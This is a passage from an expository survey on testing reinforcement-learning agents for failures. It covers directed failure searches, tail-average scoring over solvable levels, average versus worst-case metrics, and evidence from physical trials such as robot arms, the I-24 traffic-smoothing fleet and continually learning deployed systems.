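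The average loss a condition causes in use depends on its frequency as well as its severity. Suppose a controller loses 5 points when a detector is slightly noisy, which happens half the time, and 80 points when the detector fails completely, which happens 0.1% of the time. The noise lowers the average score by 2.5 points and the failures lower it by 0.08. A test that weights both conditions equally would make the failures look 16 times as important as the noise, although they contribute about a thirtieth as much to the average loss. The failures might still matter more to the operator if they cause accidents, but the operator needs to know the frequencies to decide.

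Few shift experiments measure normal conditions on the actual equipment. Chen, Hu and colleagues did so for part of their test of π0.5. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of about 0.02 radians, both of which correspond to the second of their four levels. The second level is therefore ordinary operation for that robot, and the first appears to be milder than anything it would usually meet. The logs do not show how often the robot reaches the third or fourth level. With records from a longer period, an operator could estimate how often each level occurs and weight the scores accordingly, as in a family evaluation.

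## Searching for the conditions in which an agent fails

A directed search uses evidence about the agent to pick conditions that are more likely to make it fail. This helps because random tests seldom include rare conditions, and designers can choose only the disturbances they think of.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. With random testing, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show that the car is worth releasing, and about 300 million to show it with 95% confidence. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed an early method for directing tests toward conditions in which an agent fails, and later researchers have built on it.

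### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that must stay standing and a simulated racing car that must avoid the walls. The tester controls only the starting condition, which is the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of the track. After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which is too rarely for a program to learn much about the agent's weaknesses from its failures.

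The researchers trained a neural network on the agent's training records, in which earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. The network estimates f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x. To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random poses, runs the humanoid only from the pose with the highest estimated risk, and repeats this with new poses until the humanoid falls. Scoring a pose is much faster than simulating an episode. The estimates tend to be too high because the network was trained on failures of weaker agents, but this doesn't affect the search as long as the poses are ranked correctly.

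In the median case, this search found a fall by the humanoid in 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and a crash by the car in 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. The median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car. The expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the network took another 70 minutes.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions, which may not hold. A simpler search, which replays the poses that caused falls during training, found no failures for one agent because that agent had learned to handle all of those poses. In the median case, the simpler search needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure.

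### Later searches

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of tools that learn from training records in this way. Most predict a pass or fail directly from a condition. *DreamTest* instead trains a world model, a learned imitation of the agent and its surroundings. Given a condition, the model generates several simulated episodes step by step, predicts the chance that each ends in failure, and averages the results.

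Xu and colleagues also corrected two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had assumed that the outcomes in the training log still held for the finished agent, although the agent had kept changing during training. When Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged conditions, the finished agent passed in about 60% of the recorded failures in a parking task and a humanoid task, and in 38% of those in a driving task. Researchers had also started some searches from known failures and counted exact repeats as discoveries, so Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not in the log.

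Each method then proposed 50 tests. The table shows the average number of new failures found with the search algorithm that worked best for each type of predictor. The random column is an estimate, calculated as 50 times the finished agent's failure rate.

| Task | Random tests | Best earlier predictor | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
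| Driving | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The world model's lead over the best earlier predictor could be due to chance on the humanoid task, but not on driving or parking. Its advantage over random testing was about twentyfold on parking, where failures were rarest, and twofold on driving, where they were most common.

A search can also be slower than random testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. They compared random testing with four published search methods and with their own method, PRT. PRT spreads its tests evenly over the possible conditions but favours those that a person has judged hardest, such as a pole that is already falling. These are the average numbers of tests each needed to find a first failure:

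| Task | Random tests | Four published methods | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 658 to 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 567 to 836 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 to over 96,000 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,117 to 4,008 | 525 |

On the first two tasks, all four published methods were slower than random testing. The 96 for Mountain Car is from a method called MDPFuzz and excludes 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz needed before it could start. With those tests included, MDPFuzz was about as slow as random testing.

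Lin and colleagues blame the use of rewards to guide the search. Every successful Cart Pole episode earns exactly 500 points, so the rewards can't be used to identify conditions that nearly caused a failure. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from agents that failed. PRT relies on human judgement instead, so it would lose much of its advantage if the person were wrong about what makes the task hard.

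### A test suite chosen by many policies

Most searches look for the weaknesses of one policy, and it is unclear whether the resulting tests are useful for any other. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a group of trained policies to choose tests that should be hard for policies in general:

1. Generate a candidate test, which is a game state to start from, with all later random events fixed.
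2. Run every policy in the group from that state.
3. Discard the candidate if every policy fails, because it may be impossible.
4. Otherwise, score its difficulty as the share of policies that fail.
5. Place it in a cell of a grid, according to how much the policies' paths differed and how confident they were in their choice of action.
6. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is harder than the test already there.

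With m policies, the difficulty of test x is

(1/m) Σ O(x, πⱼ) if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise,

where O(x, πⱼ) is 1 if policy πⱼ fails and 0 if it passes. The highest possible score is therefore (m − 1)/m, when only one policy passes. The grid keeps the suite varied, since a test competes only with others in its own cell.

Betten and colleagues tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained more than 100 policies per game with PPO, used 15 strong ones to choose the tests, and measured the tests' difficulty on 20 others. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

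The chosen tests were harder for the 20 new policies than tests chosen because a single policy had failed them. The failure rate was 6 to 23 percentage points higher when the candidates came from an evolutionary search, and about 5 to 17 points higher when they came from MDPFuzz. Adding policies to the group made the tests harder, but by less each time, while the computation required grew in proportion to the size of the group.

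The grid increased variety in three of the four games and reduced it slightly in Breakout, the simplest. In Space Invaders, the new policies encountered about 31 different observations per test, compared with about 2 when the researchers kept only the 2,500 hardest tests. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the 2,500 hardest tests, so that suite consisted mostly of situations that one unusual policy could handle. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly among the policies.

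The suite can reveal weaknesses in a training method as well as in a policy, because a test that many separately trained policies fail is unlikely to reflect one unlucky training run. But all 15 policies came from the same algorithm and training script, so they may fail in the same situations. Step 3 discards any situation that all 15 fail, even though a solvable one may reveal the most important weakness.

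The failure rates also don't measure how often the policies fail in ordinary play. In Seaquest, the new policies failed about 92% of the tests from the evolutionary search because the researchers had chosen those tests for their difficulty.

### Tail averages over solvable levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, measure performance in hard conditions using randomly sampled levels. They object to the usual tests on a few hand-designed levels because the choice of levels is arbitrary. Instead, they draw 10,000 random solvable levels and run the policy ten times on each. They then take the α% of levels on which the policy did worst, run it on them again, and report the success rate in the new runs. This is the tail average (CVaR) described earlier, applied to success rates.

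The second set of runs reduces the distortion from unlucky runs. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success on every level. In ten runs on each of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% of levels would show a success rate of about 58% from bad luck alone. New runs on those levels would give about 90%. When levels do differ in difficulty, the new score tends to be slightly too high, because some levels were selected only because of unlucky runs, in place of harder ones.

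Rutherford and colleagues applied this to several training methods, including their own, which concentrates on levels the agent solves only some of the time. In a robot navigation task, the methods had similar success rates over all the levels, but theirs did clearly better on the worst ones. In a maze task, most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed levels, but their tail averages differed. But this gap depended on the level generator. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed much the same even on their worst mazes.

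Testers have to check that a level is solvable before they count a failure on it. Otherwise, a search for the lowest score will favour impossible levels, which are useless for comparing policies because every policy fails on them. Such levels can be common. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) combine a level, made of rooms and objects, with a task such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Only 2.7% of these problems were solvable when they drew levels and tasks independently, mainly because the task often required objects that the level did not contain. The share rose to 83.4% when they drew tasks that mentioned only objects in the level.

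A perfect agent would therefore average 2.7% on the independent sample. Even in the better sample, nearly 17% of the problems are impossible, so every agent, including a perfect one, would score zero on the worst 10%.

Removing the impossible problems is necessary, but it changes the mix of task lengths. In the largest and fullest levels, 30.9% of independently sampled one-step tasks were solvable, compared with only 0.6% of five-step tasks. Filtering that sample would leave mostly short tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore started from the 83.4% sample and filtered it to get 10,000 solvable test problems.

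The share of training problems that were solvable also affected their comparison of training methods. When 2.7% were solvable, an agent trained on random problems solved almost nothing in the test, and two methods that select useful problems did far better. When 83.4% were solvable, random training matched them. A researcher who used only one of these problem generators could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about random training.

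There are several ways to check solvability, and each can make mistakes:

- Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a program that works out which objects the agent can reach and tries different orders of unlocking doors. The order matters because a task may require the agent to find a door that is still locked.
- Rutherford and colleagues check that a route to the goal exists. In their version with four robots, they check each route separately, so the robots could still block one another.
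- Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid's starting poses from episodes in which another trained agent had stayed upright.
- Lin and colleagues provide "oracle" agents for three of their tasks, so that others can verify that the failed tests can be passed.

A condition that no agent could handle can still matter to an operator. If more cars arrive at a junction than any signal timing can serve, the city has to deal with the queue even though no controller could have prevented it.

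### Average or worst case

People disagree about what a good score should reward. One argument for searching is that an average can hide a small group of conditions in which the agent always fails. Suppose two traffic controllers each fail on 1% of mornings across a city. The first fails on 1% of mornings at every junction, and the second fails every morning at 1% of junctions. Over the worst 1% of junctions, the first controller still fails 1% of the time, but the second always fails. Drivers at those junctions would notice, and the city could fix the problem by replacing the second controller there.

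Conversely, a worst-case score can favour agents that guard against conditions that rarely or never occur. Suppose controller A has a normalised delay of 0.80 in ordinary weather and 3.0 in very heavy snow, while controller B has a delay of 0.95 in both. B has the better worst-case score however rare the snow is, but it has the better average only if such snow falls more than 6.8% of the time. In a city where it falls 1% of the time, A averages 0.82, and choosing B would delay drivers longer on nearly every trip. Rutherford and colleagues similarly say that methods that train for the worst case are often "overly conservative" and tend to select unsolvable levels.

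Both sides need to know how often the bad conditions occur, but a search alone shows only that failures exist and where to find them. The self-driving example also shows that a tester concerned about catastrophes does not need a worst-case score. The tester can reject a dangerous car based on its average score, provided that score counts the full harm of an accident and the tester can estimate the accident rate accurately.

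Importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, makes this estimate possible. Uesato and colleagues use their failure predictor to decide how often to draw each condition. If condition x occurs with probability p(x) and the agent fails under it with probability f(x), the most efficient approach is to draw x in proportion to p(x)√f(x). The square root appears because the agent can pass on one run and fail on another under the same condition. If two equally common conditions have failure rates of 100% and 1%, the tester should draw the first 10 times as often as the second.

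Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. The 34-fold reduction for the humanoid is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding one fall, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to include every common kind.

These estimates can also help a developer choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The version chosen using the reweighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would also have been a poor choice.

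Here too, importance sampling will usually underestimate the failure rate if the predictor rates a dangerous condition as almost safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the directed ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In their experiments, p(x) came from the simulator, not from records of real use. Even with a correct failure rate, a city would still have to decide how much to care about its worst-served junctions.

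Many searches, including MDPFuzz, create new tests by altering old ones. The tester then doesn't know how likely the search was to produce each test, and so can't calculate the weights. A tester can still use the failures to identify a risky group of conditions and then sample that group at random. Suppose a search finds that a controller often fails at junctions with short lanes and heavy traffic, and city records show that these conditions make up 0.4% of operating hours. If the controller fails 60 of 200 random tests within that group, the group adds about 0.12 percentage points (0.4% × 30%) to the overall failure rate. The overall rate could be higher, because the controller may also fail in conditions that the search never reached.

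## What has been observed in physical use

A trial on physical equipment can expose a policy to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but most such trials are narrow. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published robot work by where its developers had shown that it worked:

| Level | Where the method worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only |
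| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions |
| 3 | Confined conditions in real operation |
| 4 | Diverse, representative conditions in real operation |
| 5 | A commercial product |

Level 4 comes closest to a family evaluation. Level 5 does not necessarily provide better evidence than Level 4 about the range of conditions, because a company can sell a robot after testing it in only some of the places where customers will use it.

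Walking on four legs was among the most mature uses, and several companies had built reinforcement learning into their robots. The physics of walking is fairly easy to simulate. Most of the work at levels 3 and 4 trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on the robot with no further training. Successes were much rarer for robots that work with people or with other robots. Tang and colleagues warn that their grades are partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

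### Robot arms and moved objects

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained policies directly on robot arms, so differences between a simulator and the real world can't explain their results. A person could take over the arm during training, and the policy learned from these corrections. Of the four methods they compared, HG-Dagger only imitates people, while HIL-SERL, ConRFT and their own method, SiLRI, also use reinforcement learning.

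The researchers then disturbed the finished policies on four tasks by moving the object while the robot was reaching for it or pushing it. Each method had 15 trials per task. The table shows successes on two of the tasks, closing the lid of a trash bin and hanging a decorative knot on a hook.

| Method | Bin, undisturbed | Bin, moved | Knot, undisturbed | Knot, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-Dagger | 14 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
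| HIL-SERL | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ConRFT | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLRI | 15 | 14 | 15 | 8 |

The undisturbed bin test did not distinguish between the methods, but when the bin was moved, their scores ranged from 1 to 14. SiLRI did best overall, although its success rate on the knot fell from 100% to 53%.

A fall from 15 successes to 8 is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Eight successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 79%. On the other three tasks, SiLRI had one to three fewer successes, which could easily be chance. The researchers moved the knot to only five positions and tried each three times, so the result is mostly about those five positions. The task took place in a space of about 27 by 29 by 28 centimetres.

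In the knot failures, the arm usually reached the knot but the gripper did not close. A simple imitation policy controlled the gripper, so the fall in success is only weak evidence about the part of the system that used reinforcement learning.

In *RoboWits*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the task itself. Their benchmark has 30 original tasks for a two-armed robot, plus altered versions that block the usual solution, add a misleading tool or clutter the table. Most of the tests are simulated, but they also ran three tasks on a real robot. For these they used π0, an earlier version of the π0.5 model described above, and gave it 200 human demonstrations of each original task.

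| Task | Simulation: original | Simulation: altered | Real robot: original | Real robot: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a cylinder | 22% | 8% | 30% | 12% |
| Stabilise an egg | 8% | 0% | 15% | 3% |
| Get water into a mug | 26% | 10% | 35% | 4% |

The drop in success rate from original to altered tasks persists on hardware, and simulation predicted its direction but not always its size. On the altered water task, the model kept more than a third of its original success rate in simulation but only about a ninth on the real robot. The real-robot figures are approximate, since 15% and 35% are not possible results of the 50 trials the paper specifies for each original task.

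These robots learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Some altered tasks also require movements that the demonstrations may not include. One version of the water task requires scooping, which none of the original demonstrations show. A low score could mean that the model reasons poorly about a changed scene, or that the demonstrations lacked the necessary movement.

### A hundred cars on one highway

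The largest field trial of traffic-smoothing cars as of 2023 took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. For five days, researchers drove 100 partly automated cars in the morning rush hour to damp stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic brakes and restarts for no visible reason and wastes fuel. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the trial's learned controllers, which set the car's speed while the driver steers.

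The project built on much smaller tests. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* mentions an earlier experiment with a single smart vehicle on a closed track. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) developed a controller for the highway in a one-lane simulator. The lead car replays a speed recording from Interstate 24, and a car driven by the learned controller follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind.

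Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controllers on four recordings chosen because they contained waves, and tested them on six others. With 4% of cars under control, simulated fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many waves. Estimating the saving for the whole highway would require weighting that figure by how often such waves occur. The controllers also smoothed traffic less when the researchers let simulated drivers change lanes, as real drivers do.

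The road added several complications:

- **Different cars.** Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, list three models in the fleet. The Toyotas accepted direct acceleration commands. The Nissans and Cadillacs accepted only changes to their cruise-control settings, so they needed a different controller.
- **Late information.** A central server suggested speeds based partly on traffic data that arrived about three minutes late. Lee and colleagues cite research that found delays of up to ten minutes. The simulated training had included the usual delay.
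- **Changing controllers.** The team tried several kinds of controller, not all of them learned. The design let the team choose each day's controller using results less than 24 hours old, so the five mornings were not necessarily five repetitions of one test.

The trial had unusually good measurements. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the highway had almost 300 cameras, which record more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Lee and colleagues say the cameras cover four miles and can track every vehicle there, so researchers could study the surrounding drivers as well as their own cars. But the cameras record movement, not fuel use, so any estimate of the fuel saved by other drivers depends on a model of engine fuel consumption.

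Jang and colleagues discuss smoothing benefits both in simulation and in the field. Benefits are harder to measure in the field because demand, weather and accidents on a highway differ from day to day, whereas a simulator can replay the same morning with and without the controlled cars. The camera system was also only about a month old, so there were few ordinary mornings to use as a baseline, although researchers could record more afterwards.

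The trial provides even less evidence about rare dangers. The fleet drove 22,752 miles, far too few to estimate a rate of serious crashes. In the version that Lichtlé and colleagues describe, a hand-written rule also overrides the learned policy and brakes hard if a collision could occur within six seconds. A clean safety record would therefore reflect the combined performance of the policy and the rule.

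### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven thousands of times as many miles as the Nashville fleet. According to comparisons published by the company, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

A count of injury crashes can miss a condition that driverless cars mishandle. If several driverless taxis entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction without a collision or injury, the count would not include the incident. Miles driven by one fleet are also not independent trials, because cars that share software probably share weaknesses. A closure that would confuse one human driver in a hundred could confuse every car that reaches it.

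It is unclear how much of Waymo's record is evidence about reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reinforcement learning for city driving had not got beyond simulation and strictly confined field tests. Lee and colleagues note that Waymo was already carrying passengers in Arizona without a safety driver by then, so Tang and colleagues evidently did not count its service as a success for reinforcement learning. Waymo's methods may have changed since. Its record is best read as evidence about automated drivers in general.

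### Gaps in field records

Operators choose where to run a trial and usually have good reasons to choose favourable places. The Nashville researchers needed a highway with cameras. A taxi company expands first to the roads it thinks its cars can handle. Results from such sites may not apply to the places the operator avoided, and weighting cannot correct for this because there are no scores from those places.

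Failures are also less likely than successes to reach the public record. Tang and colleagues had access only to the experiments that developers chose to report. Other drivers will notice a driverless taxi that blocks a public road, but a warehouse robot that drops a box may leave no record outside the company. Published deployments therefore cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many unsuccessful ones went unreported.

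Even a complete record of an agent's use can't show the agent's effect without a comparison. If delays fall by 10% after a city installs a learned traffic signal controller, the cause might be the controller, a school holiday or a new bypass. The city could switch between the learned controller and its old one in a random order at the same junctions, and compare the delays. This would measure the effect only at those junctions and in the conditions during the trial.

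### Agents that keep learning

Lyft used a similar design, a switchback experiment, before releasing a ride-matching system that keeps learning in use. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) cite the system as a model for others. They object to the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and retraining it only when its performance drops.

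Their argument applies when the world is too complicated for the agent to find an optimal policy in advance and the agent still receives a trustworthy reward after release. The world also changes. Lyft's own decisions move drivers around the city, which changes the next set of possible matches. Machines wear out, operators change their goals, and situations arise that never occurred in training. A frozen policy does not use the rewards that could help it adjust.

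Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft's system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Their other main example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback and release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The learning system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

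The main objection is about safety. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length and list its failures before release, but a changing agent has to be retested because an update can introduce new ones. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is also unsafe if its surroundings change. They accept that evaluation must continue while the agent learns, and recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy to take over if the agent behaves unexpectedly.

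How practical this is depends on the job. Cursor receives 400 million requests a day, so it collects about 33 million in two hours, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a programmer's time. A traffic signal gets far less feedback, and its mistakes can hurt people. The signal's reward may also be wrong. If a worn detector misses half the cars in a queue, an agent learning from it will be rewarded for neglecting that queue. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt learning, and limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted.

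Simulated retesting would help only in part. As calculated earlier, it takes about 3,000 failure-free episodes to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, so an agent that updates 12 times a day would need 36,000 episodes a day. A fast simulator could run that many, but an agent keeps learning because the world no longer matches the simulator, and an old simulator leaves out the new conditions the agent is adapting to. The operator would also have to keep updating the simulator from field records, or try each new policy at a few junctions before installing it at the rest.
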